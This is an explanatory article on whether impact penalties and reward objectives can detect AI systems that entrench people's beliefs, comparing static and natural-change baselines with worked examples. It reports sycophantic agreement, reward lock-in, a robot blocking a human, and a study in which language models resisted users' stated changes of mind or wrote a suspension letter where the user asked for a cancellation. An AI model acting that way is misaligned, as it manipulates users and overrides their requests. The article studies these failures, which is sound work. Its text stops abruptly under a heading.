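# Entrenchment and narrowing: AI influence that keeps people from changing, and whether impact penalties can detect it

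## How can keeping someone the same count as an effect?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how far its actions move the world, or a person, from a reference point. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody can write a reward that covers everything the system ought to leave alone, so some researchers have proposed penalizing disturbance in general.

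Entrenchment is influence that keeps a belief or taste the same, or strengthens it, when it would otherwise have changed. Recommender systems (software that picks posts, videos or songs for a user) and chatbots might both have this effect. Whether an impact penalty could detect it depends on the reference point its designers use to define change.

### How an impact penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty a general form. At every step the system receives

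total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The state is a description of the system's surroundings at that moment. The baseline is the state the penalty compares it with. The deviation measure, d, converts the difference between the two into a number, and β sets how much that number weighs against the task.

In one of their examples, an agent, say a robot, has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route earns 10 points and the detour 9, that breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1, and that β is 2. The robot then gets 10 − 2 = 8 for walking through the vase and 9 for going around it, so it goes around. A robot that has to make an omelette loses the same 2 points for breaking eggs, but it has no other way to earn its 10 points, so it breaks them and gets 8 rather than nothing. The penalty therefore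 prevents only the unnecessary breakage, even though nobody has told the robot anything about vases or eggs.

Designers choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The simplest baseline is a static one, which is the state of the room when someone switched the robot on. Another is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. To compute it, designers need an inaction policy, the behaviour that counts as doing nothing, such as standing still at every step. In the vase example, the choice of baseline makes no difference because nothing in the room moves except the robot.

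Unreachability, one measure of deviation, is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline from the actual state. Breaking one vase irreversibly already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. It measures how much harder each possible state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counts any state that has become easier to reach as zero, and averages the results. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more possible states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Both measures give zero when the actual state and the baseline are identical.

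### From vases to people

The state in the formula can include more than physical objects such as furniture. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) includes the user's preferences. In its model, a person's preferences at a given moment assign a value to every item the system might show. The recommender displays a list, the user picks an item, and the user's internal state then changes in a way that depends partly on the previous state and partly on the list, so what the system shows now affects what the person will like later. The state can include beliefs in the same way.

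The usual measures of a recommender's success, such as clicks, don't measure its effect on the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite those preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged. The same is true of a system that preserves a taste that would otherwise have changed. To address this, they add terms that compare the user's preferences with a reference point, and they try two: the user's initial preferences, and an estimate of how those preferences would have developed without the recommender's steering.

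Change can mean a difference from how something was before, or a difference from how it would have been without some influence. For a vase, the two are the same, because a vase stays as it is unless something acts on it. They can differ for people, who read, argue, grow older and get bored, and so change without any help from a recommender. Suppose a man supports closing his town centre to cars and rates his support at 70 out of 100. A year later he still rates it at 70. Without his news feed, he would have heard more from the shopkeepers, and his support would have dropped to 50. His support has changed by 70 − 70 = 0 points over the year, but the feed has kept it 70 − 50 = 20 points higher than it would have been.

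| | Would otherwise have stayed | Would otherwise have moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Stayed** | No effect | Entrenchment |
| **Moved** | Ordinary influence | No effect, if the move is the same |

A before-and-after comparison can show whether a person changed, but not whether the system made a difference. A static baseline is fixed at the beliefs and tastes the person had when the system was first in use, so it measures change over time and can even reward a system for preventing it. A natural-change baseline follows the beliefs and tastes the person would have developed without the system's influence, so it measures the difference the system made. This baseline is much harder to obtain because researchers can't observe the same person over the same period both with and without that influence. They have to estimate what would have happened without it from a comparison group or a model.

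A before-and-after comparison can show part of the effect of entrenchment when a view hardens. If the man's support had risen to 85, the comparison would show a change of 15 points, although the gap from his natural course would be 35. A survey that recorded only whether he was for or against the plan would show no change in either case.

### Three routes to entrenchment

A system can keep a person's belief from changing by confirming it. For example, a woman thinks the local school is failing, and each morning her news app puts reports of poor exam results at the top. Every report may be accurate, but the app has still had an effect if she would have revised her opinion after seeing a different selection.

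Narrowing is a reduction in the range of content, views or options a person encounters or chooses, compared with what they would have encountered or chosen otherwise. For example, someone listens to folk music for a winter, the streaming service recommends more folk, and he never comes across the jazz he would have enjoyed. A limited playlist does not prove narrowing, because he might have chosen the same songs without the recommendations. Narrowing also does not always lead to entrenchment. A person can change their mind after seeing a narrow range of information, or keep the same view after seeing a wide one, so what people encounter and what they come to think need to be measured separately.

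Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for whatever the user already thinks. A man who has quarrelled with his brother over an inheritance asks a chatbot whether he is in the right. The chatbot agrees and adds two reasons he had not thought of, where a friend might have asked for the brother's side. The agreement alone does not establish entrenchment, because the man may be right or may be too angry for any reply to matter. It counts as entrenchment only if a different answer, or no answer, would have led him to reconsider.

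### Reinforcement in election research

Election researchers faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (2025), in *H επιλογή του πολίτη*, the Greek edition of their 1944 book *The People's Choice*, report on how voters in Erie County, Ohio, experienced the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Interviewers questioned a panel of about 600 people every month from May until just after the vote in November.

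Interviewing the same people again revealed changes that polls of different people would miss. Of the 483 people in the comparison, 65 did something other than what they had announced in October. Their shifts largely cancelled out, so the Democratic share barely moved. In October 42 per cent of those who named a party meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41 per cent of those who voted did so.

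Even a panel cannot record changes that didn't happen. About half of the people in the study knew in May how they would vote, and voted that way in November. Lazarsfeld and colleagues argue that the campaign still had a major effect, which they call reinforcement, because it preserved decisions these people had already made. Their book describes party propaganda as "an arsenal of political arguments which serve to allay the partisan's doubts". By comparison, *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983), a history of the field, puts activation, in which the campaign brought people round to the vote their background already suggested, at about 14 per cent, and conversion to the other side at about 8 per cent.

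Much of this effect came from people selecting what they saw and heard. Roughly two-thirds of the constant partisans were exposed to more of their own side's propaganda than the opponent's, while about one in five were exposed to more of the opponent's. Keener partisans had more one-sided exposure. This happened even though Republican material was much more plentiful in the county and either side's case was fairly easy to find.

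The best evidence for reinforcement comes from people who wavered, because the interviews caught their doubts. These people, 15 per cent according to Lowery and De Fleur, began with a clear intention, lost it and later returned to it. One was a young unemployed labourer who favoured Roosevelt at first but decided in August to vote Republican because he thought two terms were enough for any president. He went back to Roosevelt after hearing a radio commentator say that Hitler and Mussolini wanted Willkie to win. Interviews held only at the beginning and end of the campaign would have missed both changes. The evidence is weaker for people who never wavered. The book describes a young salesman who supported Willkie, disagreed with his wife about it and turned to the business press for arguments. It suggests that he might have drifted away from the Republicans without those arguments. That is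 a reasonable guess about one man, but no measurement supports it.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues asked what the campaign did that the passage of time alone would not have done. They could partly answer this for interest in the election. Among people with moderate interest in August, 21 per cent of those who then read and heard more campaign material than average had become highly interested by October, against 8 per cent of those who read and heard less. Time had passed equally for both groups, but people chose how much to read, so some other difference between them may explain part of the gap. To study votes, Lazarsfeld and colleagues compared the campaign months with the three and a half years before and found far fewer changes during the campaign. But the two periods differ greatly in length, and the comparison cannot show how many people would have switched that summer if nobody had campaigned.

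The study used control groups to check whether repeated interviews changed the panel's behaviour. These were three further samples of 600 people, with each person interviewed once during the campaign. Lowery and De Fleur report few differences between the controls and the panel. The book itself mentions that panel members became more interested than the controls, but that this did not affect how the vote divided between the parties. The study could not establish what voters would have done without a campaign, because the whole county was exposed to one.

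Later writers turned reinforcement into a general rule. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) wrote that "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion" was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a study of voters in Elmira in 1948. The first ratio depends on how one counts, since half the panel was reinforced and 8 per cent converted, which is nearer to six to one. A more serious problem is that Klapper's phrase equates reinforcement with constancy. It therefore counts everyone who kept their opinion as reinforced, including people who would have kept it if they had heard nothing or had heard counter-arguments, so the ratio cannot measure how much constancy the media caused.

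Klapper saw the media as only one cause of this stability, working through other influences that mostly favour it: people pick and remember what suits them, their friends tend to share their opinions, and the acquaintances they turn to for political advice are usually loyal to the same group. He extended the claim from votes to tastes, arguing that audiences choose programmes that match what they already like. A recommender system makes some of those choices for the user, so it is harder to tell how much of the resulting constancy comes from the user.

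When two sides campaign, the measured effect of one can also depend on whether the comparison includes the other. *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, a later review, criticises this tradition for relying on people's own reports of what they had read and heard. It also argues that most campaigns contain messages that offset each other, so visible persuasion will be slight unless one candidate has a large advantage in resources or skill. Lazarsfeld and colleagues had made a similar point. They imagined a country in which one party controlled nearly all political communication, and thought that relatively few opponents would hold out under a constant stream of hostile argument. By that reasoning, the Republican campaign of 1940 may have kept many Republicans from defecting, compared with a year in which only the Democrats campaigned. Compared with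 a year in which neither party campaigned, its effect on the same voters may have been close to zero.

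## Why does a comparison with a person's starting views miss entrenchment, and even reward it?

Suppose a woman supports rent control and rates her support at 60 out of 100. She has started to have doubts, and if nobody steers her, her support closes 10 per cent of its distance to 40 each week. After t weeks it stands at

support = 40 + 20 × 0.9^t

which gives 58 after one week, 56.2 after two and about 47 after ten.

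Suppose she spends those ten weeks with one of three AI assistants. The first is agreeable and gives her a reason to dismiss any doubt she mentions, and she stays at 60. The second helps her with other things and never discusses rent control, so she ends at 47. The third argues against rent control at every opportunity and brings her down to 30. If we use a static baseline and measure deviation as distance in points, the assistants score as follows.

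| Assistant | Her support after ten weeks | Deviation from her starting view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 60 | 0 |
| Leaves the subject alone | 47 | 13 |
| One-sided | 30 | 30 |

The static baseline does flag the one-sided assistant. But it ranks the agreeable assistant best, even though that assistant stopped her from reconsidering, and it gives a 13-point penalty to an assistant that had no influence on her opinion. The scores are different when her opinion is compared with the course it would have taken anyway, as the next section explains.

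Using another formula for the deviation would not change which assistant scores best. Squaring the distances, for example, gives 0, 169 and 900. The agreeable assistant gets the best possible score under any measure that is never negative and is zero when the actual state equals the baseline.

A designer who reads these scores will draw the wrong conclusion. If the score also enters the reward that a system learns to maximize, it gives the system an incentive to agree with her. Suppose the penalty has weight β = 0.1 and applies once, at the end of the ten weeks. Leaving the subject alone then lowers the system's reward by 1.3 points and agreeing doesn't lower it at all, so a system that maximizes its total reward will agree with her even if this loses it up to 1.3 points on its actual task. If the penalty applies every week, the second assistant's deviations add up to about 83 points over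 the ten weeks, which lowers its reward by 8.3. After that, the weekly deviation keeps growing towards 20 for as long as she uses the system.

Designers would normally raise β to make a system more cautious, but here a higher β makes it give up more to keep her at 60. This doesn't require the system to have any notion of her beliefs. In trial-and-error training, smaller penalties follow agreeable replies, so those replies become more frequent.

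### The robot that takes away the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of behaviour interference, and they built a small simulation to test for it, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant laid out as a grid of squares. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and if the dish reaches the end, a hungry human eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by going around the dish or by stepping into the dish's square, which pushes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

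The experiment combined three baselines with three deviation measures. The baselines were the starting state, inaction throughout, and stepwise inaction, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The measures were unreachability, relative reachability, and attainable utility, which is based on how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of arbitrary goals has changed. Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent with each combination for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows which combinations led the agent to take the sushi away.

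| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility | Yes | No | No |

On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is interference, the two failing combinations scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it left the dish alone most of the time. A penalty meant to prevent disturbance had caused more of it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for every combination and reported the best result, so tuning did not fix the starting-state baseline. This is because interfering did not reduce the task reward, and when two routes earn the same task reward, even a small penalty determines which one the agent takes.

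Relative reachability produces this result because once someone has eaten a dish, no state that contains it can be reached again. The formula counts this as a large loss compared with the start, even though the human caused it. Unreachability avoids the problem only by accident. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

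The sushi world shows that an agent can learn to stop a human from doing something harmless, without being asked to, simply because the human's action changes the starting state. Its designers built this tiny world to expose that fault and present it as a proof of concept, so we can't infer from it how often interference would occur elsewhere.

Krakovna and colleagues expect the same problem with a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues. That method infers what people want from the state of the world when the agent arrives, assuming that people have already arranged it to their liking. The equivalent assumption about the woman in the example is that she would want to keep the opinion she held on the first day.

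Eating sushi is irreversible, but a woman who has moved from 60 to 47 might move back. A measure that counts only irreversible changes would therefore penalize her drift little or not at all, which would weaken the incentive to hold her at 60. The measure has a serious drawback, though, because Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by what the agent could achieve with its best possible behaviour. An assistant persuasive enough to talk her back up to 60 at any time could take her down to 30 and incur almost no penalty.

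### A recommender tied to initial preferences

The same problem arises when the baseline is a person's tastes. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers list some preference changes they consider safe and flag any departure from them. Their first candidate, which they call "very crude", is no change at all. For each item a user picks, designers subtract its value under the user's initial preferences from its value under the user's current preferences, then add up the differences. An item the user has only recently learned to like counts as a deviation.

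When they train a recommender, they turn this into a bonus. The system earns the value of each chosen item under the user's present preferences, plus its value under the initial ones. Suppose a listener starts out valuing folk at 1 and jazz at 0, but would value them the other way round by spring. If the recommender keeps him on folk, each folk song he picks earns 1 + 1 = 2. If it lets him move to jazz, each jazz song earns 1 + 0 = 1. Without the bonus, each song would earn 1 in either case. As with the two routes past the sushi, the task reward is equal, and keeping him on folk scores higher only because of the comparison with his initial preferences.

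Carroll and colleagues write that blindly optimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static". So they combine this distance with present engagement and their estimate of how preferences would have shifted naturally, weighting all three equally.

Carroll and colleagues tested the combination on simulated users. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for engagement alone scored 7.49 on the users' present preferences and −0.08 on their initial ones. With the two extra terms, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. Users of the second recommender therefore picked items that suited their initial tastes better than their present ones, perhaps because the initial-preference term still had a strong effect in combination. Carroll and colleagues did not train a recommender on that term alone, so their warning about static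 users follows from the form of the objective, and the paper does not measure how static those users would become.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It measures the shift from the path those preferences would have followed under a reference system, rather than from the person's starting views.

### Reward lock-in

A system can also favour a person's starting point without any impact penalty, if its task reward comes from judgements the person made early on. Developers often collect people's evaluations and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a given action. They then train the system to earn high predicted ratings. If the reward model describes one person at one moment, the system will keep serving that person as they were then.

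Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the initial-reward objective. The system tries to maximize

R₀(first action) + R₀(second action) + … + R₀(last action)

where R₀ is the score that the person would have given each action, and what followed from it, in their initial state of mind. That state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The objective looks safe at first sight. If later changes in the person's wants have no effect on the score, the system would seem to have nothing to gain by influencing them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the actions that the initial evaluations favour can also be the actions that keep those evaluations in place.

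One of their examples is a therapy chatbot. Developers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to maximize its total reward over long simulated conversations. If Charlie approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought when the reward model is learned, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. The reward model is static, so it can't account for the fact that what he wants might change.

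In their second example, which can be solved exactly, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his ordinary state of mind. Ordinary Bob scores being shown this material at −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Under the initial-reward objective, the best policy depends on which Bob the developers happened to ask. It is to leave him alone if they asked ordinary Bob, but to show him the material at every step if they asked the conspiracy theorist. In the second case, if Bob loses the belief by chance, the best policy is to show him more material to make him a conspiracy theorist again, although he would now score that at −100.

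Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for whole societies whose values stop changing, and apply it to one person who is "unnaturally kept" with a particular set of evaluations. Reward lock-in is a case of entrenchment because Bob would have changed if the system had done nothing.

A system can also lock someone in by physically getting in the way. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a human and a robot either put onions into pots or deliver finished dishes, and the human comes to like a job more by doing it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human's liking for onion work starts at 0, because at first they care only about delivering dishes, and each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1. The human then wanders into a corner of the kitchen and notices an onion that would be easy to drop into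 a pot on the way back. Doing so would help the team's score, but it would also raise the human's liking for onion work to 0.5 and lead to a new division of labour in which the human delivers fewer dishes. A robot that maximizes the human's initial evaluations therefore has a reason to block the way to the pot, which would keep the human from finding out that they enjoy onion work.

Carroll and colleagues invented the scores in these thought experiments, and they assume that the system's designers know exactly how each person's mind would change. They also say that scoring by initial judgements is only one reading of how developers use reward models. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to scoring by people's judgements after the fact, and that training recommenders on clicks is closer to scoring by whatever the user wants at each moment. The danger is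 greatest for a system that developers fit to one person and then train over long interactions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours fitting models to individuals, concedes that a system may satisfy people's current values so well that they never consider alternatives.

### When the same objective pushes people away

Serving a person's initial wishes can still change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He would not pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. By his initial evaluations, a life of poetry is still the best outcome, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps encouraging him, although he now scores every step at −10. Similarly,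 in their news feed example, a new user likes clickbait, and the feed keeps supplying it even after the user has become disillusioned with it.

Derek's case shows the difference between two designs that are easy to confuse. An impact penalty with a static baseline compares the person with their earlier self, so it would count Derek's new aversion to poetry as a deviation and discourage the assistant from causing it. The initial-reward objective compares the system's actions with the earlier self's wishes. It places no value on Derek staying the same, and in his case it rewards the assistant for changing him. Whether this objective favors changing a person or keeping them the same depends on whether the actions they first approved of tend to preserve that approval.

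### Why asking again may not help

Developers could survey people regularly, retrain the reward model and reset the baseline. In the rent-control example, suppose they reset the baseline to the woman's current view every week. The assistant that leaves the subject alone then has a deviation of 2 points in the first week, 1.8 in the second and less than 0.8 in the tenth. The total is 13 instead of 83, so the incentive to keep her view from changing is much weaker, but it remains because the agreeable assistant still scores 0. With that assistant, she is still at 60 in each new survey, and the developers can't tell from her answers that she would otherwise have been lower.

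Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If asked after a system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one. They also consider a system that checks the person's current evaluations before every action, which is the most frequent updating possible. Derek benefits, because the assistant stops encouraging him as soon as he dislikes being a poet. Bob benefits only if he loses the belief by chance, since the system then leaves him alone instead of persuading him again. As long as he believes, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Updating therefore helps people who have already changed and can say so, but it does little for someone the system has kept from changing.

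*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same loop in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers keep training these models on people's preferences, but the models' answers influence those preferences, so new data partly reflect earlier models. According to the paper, fitting a separate model to each user does not break the loop and only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

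Updating also assumes that a system will act on a new wish once the person has stated it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested this with six language models. Each model spent ten rounds of conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee four months earlier. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation's direction, such as a letter offering the employee his job back. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in all 45, and the other four models in between 26 and 44. Five of the six also received the same requests without any earlier conversation and complied every time, so the history made the difference. One model, Kimi K2.6, complied less often when the executive had earlier voiced doubts (4 of 15 runs) than when he had been firm (8 of 15), although both conversations had ended with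 him against the employee's return.

In a second scenario, a founder who had been planning to list her company on the stock exchange decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email announcing that decision. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained one announcing a pause or delay instead. Yang then had 360 people use a scripted assistant, which first helped them promote an investment. They then asked it for a letter cancelling their own investment. In one version, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of that group sent it, including 11 people who said afterwards they had meant to cancel.

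These results don't test the initial-reward objective, because nobody had trained the models on the simulated users' early evaluations. Some of the resistance may have been sensible advice to someone who had abruptly reversed a serious decision. Yang compared each response with what the user had asked for, so the results show assistants obstructing a change of mind that had already happened. They don't show whether the earlier conversations had made such a change less likely.

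## How does a baseline of natural change work, and does it register entrenchment?

A static baseline stays at 60, but a natural-change baseline moves towards 40, as the woman's opinion of rent control would have done if the assistant had left it alone. Designers have to work out what she would think by now without the assistant's influence, then penalize the assistant for any difference between that opinion and her actual one.

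### Inaction from the start

The version for robots is what Krakovna and colleagues call the inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing from the start. They take "doing nothing" to mean that the system is running but chooses a null action at every step, rather than that it was never switched on. In their sushi restaurant example, the customer would also eat the dish if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting this happen.

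Suppose that, for the rent-control assistants, doing nothing means never discussing rent control. The baseline then tracks the woman's undisturbed opinion, which reaches about 47 after ten weeks. The three assistants now score as follows.

| Assistant | Her support after ten weeks | Deviation from her starting view | Deviation from her natural course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 60 | 0 | 13 |
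| Leaves the subject alone | 47 | 13 | 0 |
| One-sided | 30 | 30 | 17 |

The agreeable assistant had the best score under the static baseline. Under the baseline of natural change, it scores almost as badly as the one-sided assistant, and the assistant that had no influence on her opinion gets no penalty. The two scores are even closer if the penalty applies every week and the one-sided assistant lowers her support by 3 points a week. Over ten weeks, the deviations then add up to about 83 points for the agreeable assistant and 82 for the one-sided one. At β = 0.1, agreeing with her for those ten weeks lowers the reward by 8.3, and raising β makes agreement less attractive instead of more.

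This works because the baseline moves and the designers know where it goes. Under those conditions, holding someone in place produces a deviation, just as pushing them does. If the woman would have stayed at 60 anyway, the agreeable assistant scores 0, which is correct because its agreement made no difference. But it also scores 0 if she would have drifted to 47 and the designers wrongly believe she would have stayed.

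The choice of deviation measure can still undo the benefit. The scores above use distance in points, but designers could use unreachability instead. Under that measure, a state is reachable if the system could bring it about in any number of steps. The agreeable assistant could start arguing against rent control tomorrow and talk her down to 47, so the baseline is still reachable and the penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted form, in which a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable. If the assistant could lower her support by 3 points a week, it would need five weeks to cover the 13 points. With a discount of 0.9 a week, the deviation would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. So entrenchment that the assistant could easily reverse registers weakly with the discount and not at all without it.

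### Inaction for one step

The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this because it replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction. Everything the agent did earlier is part of the baseline, so each action incurs a penalty only once.

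With the agreeable assistant, the woman begins each week at 60. If the assistant said nothing about rent control, she would end the week at 58, but it reassures her and she stays at 60. The deviation is 2 points a week, or 20 over the ten weeks. For the assistant that leaves the subject alone, the deviation is 0 every week. The one-sided assistant moves her down 3 points a week. Its deviation is 1 point in the first week, because she would have dropped 2 points anyway, and rises to 3.7 in the tenth, when she is already below 40 and would have drifted back up. Its total is 23.5.

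Designers need to know much less for this comparison, because they forecast her thinking one week at a time instead of ten. But the penalty depends on how much she still doubts. If months of reassurance halve the speed of her drift, from 10 to 5 per cent of the distance each week, the weekly deviation falls to 1 point, even though her opinion is now more firmly fixed.

A one-week comparison also misses anything that takes effect later. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact right after this action, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. By the time the vase falls off the end, the baseline also includes a vase on the belt, and it breaks there too. An assistant could similarly sign the woman up for a pro-rent-control newsletter that starts arriving in a month. Her opinion at the end of this week is the same with or without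 the subscription, and by the time the newsletter arrives, the subscription is part of the baseline.

The remedy is to compare two futures instead of two present states. From the actual state and from the baseline state, designers calculate what would happen next if the system did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues call these calculated futures inaction rollouts. In the vase example, the vase breaks in one rollout and not in the other, and the difference counts against the action that put it on the belt. Comparing the rollouts at a single later date would be simpler, but it would miss effects that appear after that date, so they add up the differences at every future step and give later ones less weight. For the woman's support in points, the penalty for one week's action becomes

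deviation = (1 − γ) × (gap now + γ × gap a week later + γ² × gap two weeks later + …)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. After a week of reassurance the gap is 2 points. If the assistant then goes quiet, the gap closes by a tenth each week, to 1.8, then 1.62 and so on. With γ at 0.9, the deviation comes to about 1.05. It is smaller than 2 because the effect of one week's reassurance would wear off. For the newsletter, the first few gaps are zero and the later ones are not, so the subscription now incurs a penalty in the week the assistant arranges it.

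### A definition of influence on people

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues carry the idea over from rooms and vases to minds. They use the letter θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. Over time a person passes through a sequence of such states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence when the system follows the inaction policy. A system influences the person if

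P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … given the system's behaviour) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … given the inaction policy)

Starting views have no special place in this definition, so it covers entrenchment, including the reward lock-in of Bob, the conspiracy theorist.

The definition compares probabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to know what a particular person would have done. Suppose a hundred people start at 60, and without the assistant each has an even chance of dropping to 40 or staying put. If they all talk to the agreeable assistant and stay at 60, it has influenced them, because the chance of staying has gone from a half to one. About fifty of them would otherwise have changed their minds, but nobody can tell which ones, and a before-and-after survey would show no change.

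The definition also compares whole sequences, not only where they end. An assistant that delays a change of mind by six months has influenced the person, even if they eventually reach the same opinion. The system doesn't have to gain from the influence. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a broader definition than earlier work on incentives, which left out accidental side effects. In their example, a system's only objective is to act as randomly as possible, and if its behaviour happens to change how people's judgements develop, that counts as influence. The broader definition suits entrenchment by recommender systems, where a feed that merely repeats what a user clicked on last week may keep a taste in place without any reward for doing so.

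They say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. By that standard, the static penalty from the rent-control example itself creates an incentive for influence, at least when the assistant can agree with her without doing worse at its task. The best policy is then to hold her at 60, which departs from her natural course.

However, the definition only separates influence from no influence and doesn't measure its size, so a delay of one day and a lifelong fixation both count. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a tutor who changes a student's mind about algebra counts as influencing the student, just as the agreeable assistant counts as influencing the woman. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists but acknowledge that it can be hard to say in practice what it would be.

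### Two objectives built on natural change

A definition can identify influence after it has occurred, but designers also need an objective for a system to maximize. Carroll and colleagues examine two objectives that use natural reward evolution and find faults in both.

With the natural-shifts objective, the system's actions at each moment get the score that the person would have given them at that moment if the system had done nothing up to then. When there are several ways the person might have developed, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities:

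score at step t = sum over all θ of P(θ at step t, given the inaction policy) × R(action, judged by θ)

In the example where Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy theories scores +100 at the first step, because he is a conspiracy theorist then whatever the system does. From the second step on, he would have been his ordinary self without the system's influence, and that self scores such material at −100. The best policy is therefore to show it to him once and then stop, so he recovers after one step instead of being locked in forever.

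The objective serves Derek less well. He dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep dreaming and never become one, so his natural judgements match his initial ones and the system still pushes him into poetry. Carroll and colleagues find the same failure in their news feed example. A new user who likes clickbait would go on liking it if the feed showed ordinary news, so the system serves clickbait and the user becomes disillusioned. In both cases the system moves people away from their natural course, even though the objective takes its standard of judgement from that course.

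For the same reason, the natural-shifts objective may not stop the agreeable assistant. It gives each reply the rating the woman would have given if her support had been drifting towards 47. At 47 she might still enjoy hearing a good argument for rent control. If she would, the reassuring replies score well, and the fact that her support is still at 60 doesn't affect the score.

The constrained real-time objective closes this gap by adding natural change as a constraint. The system maximizes the person's evaluations as they are at each moment, but it may choose only policies that keep every sequence of cognitive states exactly as likely as it would have been without the system's influence. This rules out both the agreeable assistant and the one-sided one. An assistant may still help the woman with other things, but only if this doesn't affect her opinions or anything else in her cognitive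 state.

Hardly any real assistant could meet this condition, and Carroll and colleagues call the objective possibly "impractically conservative". In most of their examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energized, is glad of the nudge, and from then on wants to be nudged even when she is tired. If it doesn't, she stays tired. The constraint forbids the nudge because she would naturally stay on the couch. The natural-shifts objective also leaves her there. Carroll and colleagues see this as a weakness of both objectives, since a system that takes natural change as its standard isn't aiming to help people do better than they would have alone.

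### Estimating natural change for a recommender

The 2024 paper takes the natural course as given, but the 2022 work on recommenders proposes a way to estimate it from data a platform already has. For each user, Carroll and colleagues start with the lists of items the recommender displayed and the item the user picked from each list. These records don't show the user's preferences directly.

To infer preferences from choices, they assume a choice model in which a user is more likely to pick an item if it has a higher value under the user's current preferences, and if that kind of item is more common in the list. They then train a neural network on the records to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from the user's history so far. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of which item the user will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its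 predictions match the real choices. To do this, the network also has to learn how preferences change in response to what people see.

Designers can then use the network to simulate a recommender they haven't released. The recommender produces a list, the network simulates a choice from it, and the designers add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how the preferences of a group of users would develop.

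Estimating the natural course takes an extra step, because the users in the records have already used a recommender. Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer, from a user's later choices, the preferences the user probably had at the start. A third network then predicts how those preferences would have developed if the user had been in a different system all along.

The baseline still needs a system to represent no influence. Carroll and colleagues write that natural change would ideally be what happens to a user who knows about all the available content and has full control over how their own preferences develop. Nobody has data on such users, so the researchers instead use a recommender that shows a random selection, which at least isn't designed to steer users. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. A random feed may affect people differently from having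 no recommender, but a platform could run or simulate it.

### What the distance formula measures

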